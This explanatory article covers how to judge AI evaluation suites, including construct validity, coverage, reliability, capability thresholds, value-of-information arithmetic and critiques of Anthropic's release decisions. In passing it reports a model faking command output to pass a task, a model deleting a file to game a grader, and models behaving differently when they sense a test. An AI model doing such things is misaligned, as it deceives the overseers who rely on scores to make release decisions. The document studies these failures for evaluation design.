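# How to judge an AI evaluation suite: validity, coverage, reproducibility and use in decisions

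## What is an evaluation suite, and what does it mean to judge one?

An evaluation suite is a collection of tests that someone runs on an AI system to make a decision about it. A developer may want to know whether a new model is safe to release, a government whether the model needs stricter access controls, and a business whether the model can handle customers' complaints. Much of the writing on suites concerns dangerous abilities, such as helping an attacker break into computer networks, because decisions about these are hard to reverse.

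*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) points out that a test that misses a dangerous ability can lead to a risky release, while one that is too strict can hold back a useful model and make people trust the tests less when a real danger appears. Anyone who relies on a suite therefore needs to know how good the suite is, separately from how good the model is.

Judging a suite means examining its tests rather than an AI system. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) call this kind of examination of an evaluation method "meta-evaluation" in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*. A recent review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), does this by grading studies as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". An "insufficient" grade means that a study's findings cannot reliably support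 claims about the ability in question, regardless of how the models scored.

### The parts of an evaluation

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a common format in cybersecurity contests, the organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, inside a program or file, and the contestant has to find and submit it. When testers give such a challenge to an AI system, it is an *item*, meaning a single question or task. A language model on its own only produces text, so testers add a *scaffold*, software that turns the model's output into actions, such as typing commands, and passes the results back to it. The score therefore belongs to the pair of model and scaffold, which *Messier* (2026), a corpus of test runs from many benchmarks, defines as an "agent". A *grader* then decides whether the attempt succeeded. The grader can be a program that compares two strings, a second language model with marking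 instructions, or a person.

An *evaluation* is the whole procedure of giving a system items under stated conditions and scoring what it does. A *benchmark* is a published evaluation with fixed items and a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Usage varies, however. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks, and notes that others call this a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole. The American standards agency NIST set a deadline of 6 October 2026 for comments on the definitions of basic testing terms, as part of the consultation on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

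The disagreement over "suite" matters more in practice. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI developer Anthropic, defines a suite as a collection of tasks for measuring particular capabilities or behaviours. Its example is a customer-support suite with tasks on refunds, cancellations and escalations. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a set of bioinformatics tests, uses almost the same definition. Gekker and colleagues instead define a suite as a collection of evaluations "designed to assist with a specific risk-related decision".

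Defining a suite by the decision it informs gives critics a standard to judge it against. Thirty tasks about refunds may well be too few for deciding whether an agent should issue refunds without supervision, though they are neither too few nor too easy in themselves. The same tasks can make a good suite for one decision and a poor one for another. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes a similar view of machine-learning benchmarks, following an account in which validity is a property of how people interpret or use a score, not of the instrument that produced it.

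### From item to decision

An evaluation suite informs a decision through a series of steps. The system answers the items, the grader scores the answers, someone interprets the scores as a claim about the system, and the claim supports a decision. The idea comes from educational testing, where the measurement theorist Michael Kane analysed the use of a test as a series of inferences. Cook and Hatala (2016) explain his scheme in *Validation of educational assessments*, for people who assess health professionals in simulations. An examiner infers a score from an observed performance, then infers from several scores how the candidate would do across the whole range of the test, then in real life, and finally infers what to do about the candidate. Any one of these inferences can be wrong even if the others are right.

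The step from item to answer assumes that the system reached its answer by doing the task. Gekker and colleagues recount a case from Abramovich and colleagues in which a model had to extract a flag from a file. The model wrote a command and its output without running anything. The output was correct, and the model passed. The challenge had been in its training data, so the pass is weak evidence that the model could do the work.

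Graders can reject correct answers. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench. A researcher there looked into the failures and found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had a random element that made an exact match impossible. The score rose to 95% with the bugs fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, so the grader can't account for the whole increase. Graders can also give high scores to bad answers. In a debugging task that Gekker and colleagues describe, the score depended on producing the same content as a certain file. The system deleted the file, output an empty string and got a nearly perfect score.

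Even if the answers and the scores are sound, they may not support the claim that someone bases on them. Testers have several times used challenges from CSAW, a long-running cybersecurity contest, to measure models' ability to attack computers. Some of those challenges have little to do with security. One, "ezMaze", calls for a breadth-first search through a maze, which is general computer science. A model that solves it earns a point towards "cyber capability" without having shown anything that would help an attacker.

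The last step can fail even when the claim is true. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with the disease. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because the result is often high in men without cancer, which leads to biopsies and anxiety, and because treating the cancers it does find often leaves patients no better off. It remains useful for monitoring men after treatment. The same problem arises in AI testing. A model may succeed at 5% of the tasks, but Gekker and colleagues say that whether 5% is dangerous depends on the threat. That rate might be ample for an attacker who can retry easily but worthless to one who gets a single chance.

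### What to look for in a suite

*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the ability, or construct, it is supposed to represent. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of people making claims about "mathematical reasoning" when the benchmark has measured accuracy at answering maths problems. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that a common cause of such mismatches is that researchers go from a loose idea to a test with little or no effort to spell out what they mean by the idea.

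A suite also needs *coverage*, meaning that its items should represent the range of tasks and conditions that matter to the decision. Complete coverage is usually impractical. Software vulnerabilities, for instance, come in too many kinds for any practical suite to include them all. Gekker and colleagues ask how many similar failures it takes to conclude that a model would fail on the rest, but they offer no formula. Designers can still vary the type of flaw, the setting of the attack and the programming language. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the usual shortfall as a test that covers only the easily measured part of the construct.

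Judging a suite also involves checking whether the *items are correct*. A competent system should be able to solve each task as written, and the grader should accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts, working independently, should reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. Even careful teams make mistakes here. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, found tasks in its own benchmark where the agent was instructed to reach a stated score but the grader required a higher one, so models that followed the instruction lost marks.

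*Reliability* is how little a score moves when things that should not matter change, such as the sample of items or the run. *Reproducibility* is whether another team gets the same result with the same materials and settings. Neither is guaranteed with language models, because their answers vary from run to run even at "temperature zero", the setting that should remove random choice, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns. The scaffold also matters. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) examined eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds to see whether a small subset of tasks could stand in for a full test. When the scaffold changed, predictions of how agents would rank stayed accurate, but predictions of their actual scores got worse. This is tolerable if the goal is to rank agents, but it is a problem if a decision depends on whether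 a score passes a threshold.

*External validity* is whether a test result holds in real use. Some developers, for good safety reasons, run dangerous-capability tests on machines with no internet connection, but real attackers have internet access. A model may also behave differently when something in its input suggests it is being tested.

A suite has *decision-relevance* when some possible result would change the decision-maker's action. Otherwise, the work put into it is wasted. Cook and Hatala note that medical students learn a version of this rule, which is not to order a test if it won't change how they treat the patient. Gekker and colleagues developed their approach at the security company Irregular, whose *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* frames the question as "evaluating them for what?" and recommends that designers name the decision before they write any tasks.

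A suite can have some of these qualities and lack others. Reliability is the one most likely to mislead, because it is comparatively easy to demonstrate. A grader that wrongly rejects "96.12" will reject it on every run, so repeated runs can agree closely on a score that is far too low. Cook and Hatala argue more generally that plentiful evidence of reliability does not remove the need for evidence about content or consequences.

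Improving one quality can damage another. Gekker and colleagues describe a task meant to test whether a model can discover a flaw in a program. If the model has internet access, it may look up a published account of the flaw, and the test then measures the use of known flaws. If the testers cut the connection, the test measures something closer to discovery but no longer resembles a real attack. Averaging the qualities into one overall mark would therefore be a mistake, because a high mark for repeatability doesn't make up for testing the wrong ability.

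### An example: 18 tasks out of 120

A hypothetical developer has finished a new model and must decide whether to release it without extra safeguards against cyber misuse. Its testers have a suite of 120 tasks in four groups of 30. Before the test, the developer decided to add the safeguards if the model solves at least 24 tasks (20%) and to release it without them otherwise. This cutoff is a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which the developer will act differently.

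| Group of tasks | Tasks | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| Writing code that exploits a flaw | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Moving between machines in a network | 30 | 2 | 7% |
| Avoiding detection by security software | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| Whole suite | 120 | 18 | 15% |

The decision-maker receives one line, "15%, below the threshold". The arithmetic is correct, and the developer chose the rule before seeing the result. Is that enough to make the decision?

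The table shows that the model solved a third of the tasks on finding flaws. That is some reason to hesitate, because an attacker who is skilled at everything else may need no more help than that. The total score doesn't show this, and it also wouldn't show if a group of tasks measured the wrong thing. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that this second problem is visible only in the results for individual items.

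The model's score of zero on the 30 tasks that test avoiding detection is also odd. The model may be unable to avoid detection, but Anthropic has found that when the most capable models fail every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. Failing 30 different tasks is not the same as failing one task many times, and a true zero on hard tasks is quite possible. Still, if all 30 tasks turned out to be broken and the testers dropped them, the model would have 18 successes in 90 tasks, which is exactly 20%, and it would get the safeguards.

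## Which decision is the suite for, and could its result change that decision?

The hypothetical developer fixed its cutoff of 24 solved tasks before the test. Setting a cutoff like this should be the last step of a longer preparation. In 2024 Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, published four steps for designers to take before building any test: naming the decision, modeling the threats, deriving the critical capabilities and setting a threshold for each capability.

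Gekker and colleagues illustrate the steps with an official who must decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed. The official worries that the system could enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure.

### From the decision to the threshold

The designers need to define the decision more specifically than "deployment." They need to know whether the official will rely on the tests alone, and whether experts will interpret the results or software will turn them into a verdict. Gekker and colleagues assume that experts will interpret them, and that the official cares only about the coming year and one jurisdiction. These limits save work, since nobody has to write a nuclear scenario for a jurisdiction with no nuclear plants.

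The designers can also ask whether the evidence would better suit a smaller decision, since evidence too weak to justify a release may be good enough for a choice that the company can undo. In a worked example from *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the question of whether a company called RobotCorp should deploy a product is replaced with whether it should keep funding the safety controls and evidence that a later deployment decision would need. The record lists the head of product development as the decision-maker and notes that the company could reverse a decision to halt the work.

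The threats come next. A *threat model* is a broad category of harm, such as AI enabling security experts to make weapons that only states could build before. A *risk scenario* adds details such as the target or the period. In one of Irregular's scenarios, a talented developer quickly writes ransomware and sells it to several criminals. In the official's case, Gekker and colleagues narrow the threat to insiders, meaning developers who already work at the infrastructure.

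The designers then look for the abilities that would make a critical difference to these attackers, which could be by removing a bottleneck, covering the hardest part of the work or letting an attack grow in scale. Insiders can already program and know the site, so the official would learn little from testing the model's general programming or its ability to scout the target from outside. Gekker and colleagues choose *lateral movement*, which means getting from one machine to others inside a network while still being able to run malicious code.

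The last step is to decide how much of that ability is too much. Gekker and colleagues set the threshold at code that succeeds 10% of the time in moving through the network and doing damage, such as wiping a server. They suggest testing the code against the security products that the infrastructure uses.

These steps could change which number matters to the hypothetical developer. If its main worry were insiders, it should look at the model's 2 successes in 30 network tasks before the 18 in 120. A 10% threshold on the network tasks would be 3 successes, so the model would be one short.

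### What a threshold has to do

Irregular sets three requirements for a capability threshold. It must be reasonably convenient to measure, so a phrase like "high-school level" is acceptable only if experts can tell what it means for that ability. It must be tied to the threat, with an explanation of why a model at that level makes the harm more likely. It should also be easy to resolve, meaning that experts who look at the results mostly agree on whether the model has crossed it.

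Irregular considers the last demand crucial. Experts who disagree while designing an evaluation may make it less effective, but they still have time to change it. If they disagree once the results are in, the decision-maker must decide without a clear answer. By then everyone can see which reading of the threshold would permit the release, so impartial discussion is harder.

For the same reason, Irregular prefers capability thresholds to *risk thresholds*, which state how much risk is acceptable. The link between capability and risk is complicated, and Irregular wants people to debate it before the test. Someone still has to defend the claim that danger begins at 10% rather than 2%, and Gekker and colleagues give no derivation for their figure.

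The designers also have to choose which kind of risk they mean, because each kind needs different tests. Irregular distinguishes *absolute risk*, the direct risk from a system; *marginal risk*, the increase over what people could already do with other tools and public information; and *residual risk*, the risk that remains if nobody bypasses the safeguards. A model that writes fraudulent emails no better than existing free tools would add little marginal risk, even if the emails do harm.

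### What makes a single evaluation useful

Much of the advice on individual tests follows from the need to relate a score to a threshold. Irregular wants realistic tasks, because success at a security riddle is hard to connect to an attack. The tasks should also be absent from the model's training data. As a rule of thumb, a modified version of a published task is different enough if connecting the two is harder than solving the new task, though Irregular admits this is difficult to check.

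The difficulty should be explicit too, and the designers should be confident that no easier solution exists. Zhang and colleagues measured the difficulty of security challenges by how long the first human team took to solve them, and found this a good indicator for their set. Gekker and colleagues warn that it may not work for other sets. Some cryptography challenges take a long time only because a computer has to try many possible keys, even though the method is obvious from the start.

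Evaluators should specify exactly which skill a test covers. Tests of "malicious code creation", "writing malware" and "writing code that evades the three most common EDR products" (software that detects attacks on individual computers) would produce different results, and a decision may depend on only one of them.

Finally, the scoring should match the threat and give more detail than pass or fail where the decision needs it. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a model that completes 90% of a procedure but fails at the last step gets zero. That may be right if the worry is a model that acts alone. But the first 90% may be the dangerous part when a model is helping a human attacker, and Zhang and colleagues' separate scores for sub-tasks are then more informative.

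All of this is practitioners' advice. Gekker and colleagues call their work a perspective paper and say that validating the guidelines experimentally would be valuable future work. They do not compare suites built this way with suites built in other ways. Irregular builds evaluations for governments and AI companies, which gives it both experience and a commercial interest in careful design.

INESIA, the French evaluation institute, advises evaluators with limited resources to first establish which decision their work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) relays this advice in its post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The reporting template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has a place for the same information, including which outcomes would trigger which actions.

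A suite can inform decisions other than whether to release a system. In *From More to Better*, Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026) draw on a discussion among researchers from universities and technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They want every evaluation to have a clear role in decision-making, which may be to help developers find and fix a weakness in a coding agent. Whether the weakness should block a launch depends on how often users would meet it and how serious the consequences would be.

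Someone also has to be able to act on the finding. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one company's deployment, assumes that an evaluation has value only if a repair depends on it. The company received findings every two weeks but changed its production system only three times in five months. This suggests that repairs were scarcer than information, although bundling many changes into each release would produce the same pattern.

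### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

A genuine success shows that a model can do a task under the test's conditions. If the task is close enough to the harmful act, one success may be enough to *rule the danger in*, meaning to establish that the model has the dangerous ability. The main checks are whether the grader was right and whether the model did the work instead of recalling an answer.

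A failure is harder to interpret. It supports *ruling the danger out* only under further assumptions:

- The task was solvable, and the grader would have accepted a correct solution.
- The model was trying, and the testers drew out its best performance with suitable instructions, tools and numbers of attempts.
- Real attackers would not have better software or more time.
- The tasks cover the routes by which the model could cause the harm.

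The assumption about tools can be wrong. In one of Anthropic's automated evaluations of AI research ability, Claude Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one, so a tester who had only the standard scaffold would have greatly underestimated the model.

Designers can make it easier to rule out a dangerous capability by testing a simpler one. For example, someone who can't boil an egg can't run a restaurant kitchen. Anthropic's "rule-out" evaluations work this way, as early proxies for its capability thresholds. If a model fails an easy proxy after a fair attempt, it very probably lacks the harder ability. But passing doesn't show that it has the harder ability, so a suite of such proxies stops being informative once models start to pass them.

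A developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability may still be able to release the model, but it needs evidence about its safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) compares test results from before and after a developer adds safeguards. If the tests find no dangerous ability without safeguards, the model may be safe to deploy even if it agrees to help with dangerous requests with them, because its help would be of little use. If the tests do find a dangerous ability and the model still agrees to help after safeguards are added, the developer needs stronger measures before deploying it.

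### What a test result is worth

Whether a result could change a decision depends on what the decision-maker would do without it. Suppose the hypothetical developer thinks, before any test, that its model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause a loss of 100, in whatever unit the developer uses. Safeguards would prevent that entire loss but cause a loss of 5 themselves.

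With no test, releasing the model without safeguards has an expected loss of 10 (10% of 100). Adding safeguards has a loss of 5, so the developer should add them. A suite can improve on this decision only by giving the developer good enough reason to leave them out. If the model solved 24 or more tasks, the developer would add safeguards, as it would have done without the test.

Now suppose that the suite flags 70% of dangerous models, a share known as its *sensitivity*, and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Among 1,000 models like this one, the results would be:

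| | Flagged (24 or more solved) | Cleared (fewer than 24) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Safe | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All models | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

If the developer follows the suite, it loses 5 on each of the 160 flagged models (800 in total) and 100 on each of the 30 dangerous models that the suite cleared (3,000 in total). The combined loss is 3,800, or 3.8 per model. The suite reduces the expected loss per model from 5 to 3.8, so it is worth 1.2 per model for this decision, and the developer should not spend more than that to run it.

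The cleared column gives the same result. Of the 840 cleared models, 30 (3.6%) are dangerous, so releasing a cleared model without safeguards has an expected loss of 3.6, less than the loss of 5 from adding them. The developer should leave the safeguards out only if the chance of danger is below 5%.

With a less sensitive suite, a clear result may not bring the chance down that far. If *s* is the sensitivity, the expected loss from following the suite is

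10(1 − *s*) + 5(0.1*s* + 0.09) = 10.45 − 9.5*s*.

The first term is the loss from dangerous models that the suite misses, and the second is the loss from applying safeguards to every model it flags. The total equals 5, the loss without a suite, when *s* is about 57%. If *s* is lower, the developer should keep the safeguards whatever the result.

| Sensitivity | Chance of danger after a clear result | Best action after a clear result | Expected loss | Value of the suite |
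|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8% | Keep safeguards | 5.0 | 0 |
| 70% | 3.6% | Release without them | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 1.2% | Release without them | 1.9 | 3.1 |

A clear result (no danger found) from a suite with 50% sensitivity lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 5.8%, so the suite is informative. But it is worthless for this decision, because the decision-maker would take the same action at either probability.

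Whether a result could change the decision depends as much on the developer's starting belief as on the suite. If the developer initially put the chance of danger at 30%, the suite would need a sensitivity of about 89% before a result that didn't flag danger could justify release without safeguards. If the developer put it at 2%, it would release without safeguards by default. The suite could then change the decision only by flagging danger, and a sensitivity of about 26% would be enough for that.

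A different threshold might also be better. Suppose that a threshold of 15 solved tasks instead of 24 would catch 90% of dangerous models but also flag 30% of safe ones. The expected loss would fall to 2.8, because missing a dangerous model does much more harm here than flagging a safe one. Under that rule, the model that solved 18 tasks would get the safeguards.

Nobody knows precisely how sensitive a dangerous-capability suite is, because testers have no large collection of known dangerous models. Safeguards also rarely prevent every loss. The developer can still use the calculation in reverse, to work out what sensitivity it would need and then ask whether it believes the suite has it. For example, if the 30 tasks on avoiding detection turned out to be broken, a dangerous model would have to get its 24 successes from the other 90 tasks. It would then need a success rate of 27% instead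 of 20%, and the suite would miss a larger share of dangerous models.

### Whether practitioners decide on the basis of benchmarks

The calculation describes how a decision-maker should use a result. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports what people actually do, based on interviews in September 2024 with 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight in product development and three in policy.

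All of them used benchmarks to compare models, and few treated a score as an absolute measure of what a model could do. A poor score was more likely to disqualify a model than a good score was to qualify it. One research engineer said that a very bad result could be a "hammer blow" to a project.

For the researchers interviewed, beating the previous best score could be enough to count as progress, and one said that a paper which failed to do so would not get published. People in product and policy needed more before they would act. A software developer said of decisions based on benchmarks, "I've never seen someone launch or not launch", and a research scientist said he got nervous when colleagues called a model launchable because of a benchmark. Many interviewees were building their own tests for the uses they cared about.

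The developer's remark doesn't settle the matter even within this small group. When Hardy and colleagues labelled passages in the transcripts, they marked a decision made directly on a benchmark result 10 times, a result that influenced a decision 14 times, and no influence twice. One person could account for several of these labels, and some of the decisions were much smaller than a launch.

The study has other limits. The researchers recruited partly through their own networks and referrals, most interviewees were men, and few had rejected benchmarks altogether. Interviewees may also have described their decisions as more careful than they were. The interviews mainly concern public benchmarks, which their designers did not build for the interviewees' decisions, so the study provides little evidence about how a company uses a suite designed for its own release rule.

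### When the tests no longer settle the threshold

Anthropic's release documents show that a suite meant to rule out an ability can become less able to do so as models improve. The company's scaling policy ties safeguards to ability thresholds. One threshold, AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. In 2025, the system card released with Claude Opus 4.5 said that confidently ruling out such thresholds was becoming increasingly difficult. Anthropic repeated this in February 2026 in the card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that had roughly reached the score limits Anthropic had set in advance for a straightforward rule-out.

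A model that reaches those scores has passed the easy proxies but may still be unable to do the job. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, based mainly on staff impressions of its work on long, complex tasks and a survey of 16 employees. According to the card, none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate the job with current or near-future scaffolds, though some felt it would already be close to the threshold with sufficiently powerful scaffolds and tools.

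The same card describes a different problem with CBRN-4, a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on a set of biology tasks, but in a trial with experts it was slightly less helpful to participants and made critical errors that would have caused their protocols to fail. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold but called this conclusion less clear than it would like. It said it had a limited understanding of who the attackers might be, which abilities they would need and how those abilities would translate into real risk. These gaps belong to the second and third of Irregular's steps, so harder biology tests alone would not close them.

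Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cybersecurity. Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of the tasks in the Cybench benchmark with 30 attempts at each, and 66% of the tasks in the CyberGym benchmark with one attempt at each. Anthropic said that its current benchmarks could no longer track progress in this area, and that it would invest in harder tests and in monitoring for misuse.

For AI research, Anthropic also changed what it would do when in doubt. It had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to the standard that its policy requires above the AI R&D-4 threshold. Compliance would therefore no longer depend on a difficult judgement about the model's ability. The hypothetical developer would likewise keep the safeguards and stop using the suite to make this decision if a clear result could not bring its estimate below 5%. The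 important evidence would then be about the safeguards. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the February version of the sabotage report and received a revised version from Anthropic in March.

The survey drew stronger criticism. Anthropic relied on it again in its February 2026 Risk Report, the first under version 3 of its policy, to argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but called the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

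METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the key question, which was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 49%. The hypothetical developer should add safeguards at any chance above 5%, so these two estimates would lead it to opposite decisions.

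Five of the 16 employees first gave an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It noted that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the results. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as thinking the model was below the threshold.

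METR also objected to the threshold itself. AI systems that could not fully automate research might still carry out all the experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. This could speed up AI progress dramatically and lead to the harms that Anthropic was worried about. If METR is right, the threshold fails Irregular's demand for a close connection to the threat, and even a perfect survey about full automation would not show that the risk was low.

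METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion partly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and partly because the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. That is reasonable evidence about the model's risk, but the months of public use could not have informed the decision to release it.

METR dropped two complaints from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the account of the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements in the question. METR's main objections to the survey remained. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but requested no redactions, and METR says it wants to limit such rights in future.

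The blogger thezvi made a related complaint about Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that the company essentially conceded versions of his objections at several points but left its conclusions unchanged. He also thought it odd that the report's core threats still did not include cyber risks.

Later system cards rely on comparison. In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, described that model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Hardy and colleagues' interviewees trusted benchmarks to compare models, so this is a more modest use of test scores than declaring a model safe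 in absolute terms. It still needs a sound assessment of the earlier model, because any mistake in that assessment carries over to each new model that the developer clears by comparison.

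## Does a benchmark measure the ability it is named after?

The hypothetical developer's threshold of 24 solved tasks makes sense only if the tasks measure the ability to attack computers. People make a similar assumption whenever they read a score on a "reasoning" benchmark as a measure of reasoning. They can't check this assumption directly, because they can observe only a system's answers.

Psychologists faced the same problem with traits such as personality, and much of the work on the validity of AI benchmarks borrows their methods.

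### Construct validity in psychology

In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a construct, such as anxiety, gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called these relations a *nomological network*. A theory of anxiety might predict that anxious people sleep badly and that scores on an anxiety test rise before an exam. If the scores behave as predicted, researchers have more reason to trust both the test and the theory. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work in its framework for AI, and quotes Cronbach and Meehl's remark that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

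Four years later, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check a test with data. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and calculate how strongly each pair of results correlates. Two tests of the same trait should agree even if their methods differ, and should agree with each other more than with tests of other traits. Campbell and Fiske also wanted to know how much agreement came from the method alone. Two questionnaires about different traits may correlate only because some people tick "yes" to everything.

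Samuel Messick later argued for treating all evidence about a test, including evidence about the consequences of using it, as evidence of construct validity. Michael Kane's scheme is more of a working method. The test's user writes out the series of inferences that lead from performance to decision and concentrates on the most doubtful ones.

Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen objected in 2007 that Messick's broad view of validity undervalues practical usefulness. Salaudeen and colleagues make a similar point about AI. If accuracy on olympiad maths problems reliably predicts accuracy on textbook algebra, a user can rely on the prediction without knowing whether the problems measure "mathematical reasoning". That may be enough for someone choosing a maths tutor. But a developer worried about a rare catastrophe has few past outcomes to predict from, so it has to argue that the test measures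 the relevant underlying ability, or construct.

### Five kinds of evidence

*Content evidence* shows that the items test the ability and cover it. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined benchmarks of stereotyping and found items that state facts, such as that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim. Liu, Blodgett and colleagues point out in *ECBD* (2024) that a model that favours such a sentence is probably not showing a harmful stereotype.

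*Criterion evidence* comes from comparing scores with an outside standard that people already trust. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest checking whether accuracy correlates with results on real exams from graduate programmes.

*Predictive evidence* is criterion evidence in which the outcome comes after the test. The hypothetical developer would have this evidence if models that solved more of its 120 tasks later gave real attackers more help.

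*Convergent evidence* is agreement between tests of the same thing. For example, two benchmarks of refusal, a model's tendency to turn down harmful requests, should rank models similarly.

*Discriminant evidence* is the lack of strong agreement between tests of different things. If a benchmark of social bias ranks models in the same order as a maths test, it may be measuring something closer to maths.

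### How the evidence needed grows with the claim

People can draw several claims from one score, and some of those claims need much more support than others. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish claims about a *criterion*, which someone can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which nobody can. They work through claims of increasing breadth that people might base on GPQA:

| Claim from a high GPQA score | Evidence it needs |
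|---|---|
| The system accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in three sciences | The questions cover those sciences, and the result holds in the settings the claim is about |
| The system accurately answers scientific questions in general | The same, plus a demonstrated link between GPQA accuracy and wider question-answering |
| The system can reason | The same, plus evidence that GPQA measures reasoning and not something else |

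The first claim is fairly well supported, because experts wrote the questions and experts answer them much better than non-experts do. The choice of experts may still have left some subfields with few questions.

The second claim needs criterion evidence. Human experts' accuracy provides one standard, but Salaudeen and colleagues consider only the evidence in the GPQA paper here, which doesn't compare GPQA with established exams or track how systems later do on other scientific work.

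The third claim needs convergent and discriminant evidence, and *structural* evidence that the test reflects the parts of reasoning and how they fit together. The GPQA paper doesn't correlate its scores with other tests of reasoning. High accuracy could also come from specialised knowledge or memorised material. The benchmark's designers tried to address this by letting non-experts search the web, but a time limit may have made the questions harder for them in a way unrelated to reasoning.

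A nomological network would set out how scientific reasoning relates to medical reasoning, memory and other abilities. Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI evaluation lacks one. Without it, someone who sees a model reason well about physics has no agreed basis for expecting it to reason well about medical diagnosis.

A benchmark score that fails to support one claim may still support a narrower one. Salaudeen and colleagues grade each claim on the same three-step scale that the 2026 review of loss-of-control evidence uses. They also want the standard of evidence to rise with the possible harm, so that a claim about reasoning in medical triage needs stronger evidence than one about reasoning in puzzle games.

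The hypothetical developer needs little more than a sound grader to claim that the model solved 10 of these 30 tasks on finding flaws. It needs evidence that the 30 tasks resemble ordinary commercial software to claim that the model can find flaws in such software. The release decision depends on the claim that the model lacks dangerous cyber ability, which is a claim about a construct.

Designers can collect some of this evidence while they build a test. Liu and colleagues adapted a method from educational testing called evidence-centred design. Designers first state who will use the benchmark, on which systems, and how to interpret the results. They then make five sets of choices: which capabilities to measure, which items could reveal them, how to present the items to a model, which items to use, and how to turn the answers into scores. They describe and justify each set of choices, and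 support the justification with evidence. Liu and colleagues examined three well-known benchmarks (BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM) this way and found poorly defined capabilities and many choices without justification or validation.

### What 445 papers offered as evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. The review started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the final 445.

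One reviewer read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims based on it. The results included:

| What the papers did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Treated it as a composite of several abilities | 61.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Reused items from existing benchmarks, at least in part | 42.6% |
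| Selected items at random, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Scored by exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of a similar kind | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |

Of the papers that defined what their benchmark measured, 47.8% were defining something contested, such as "harmlessness", which has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the 445 papers gave a definition that most people in the field would accept.

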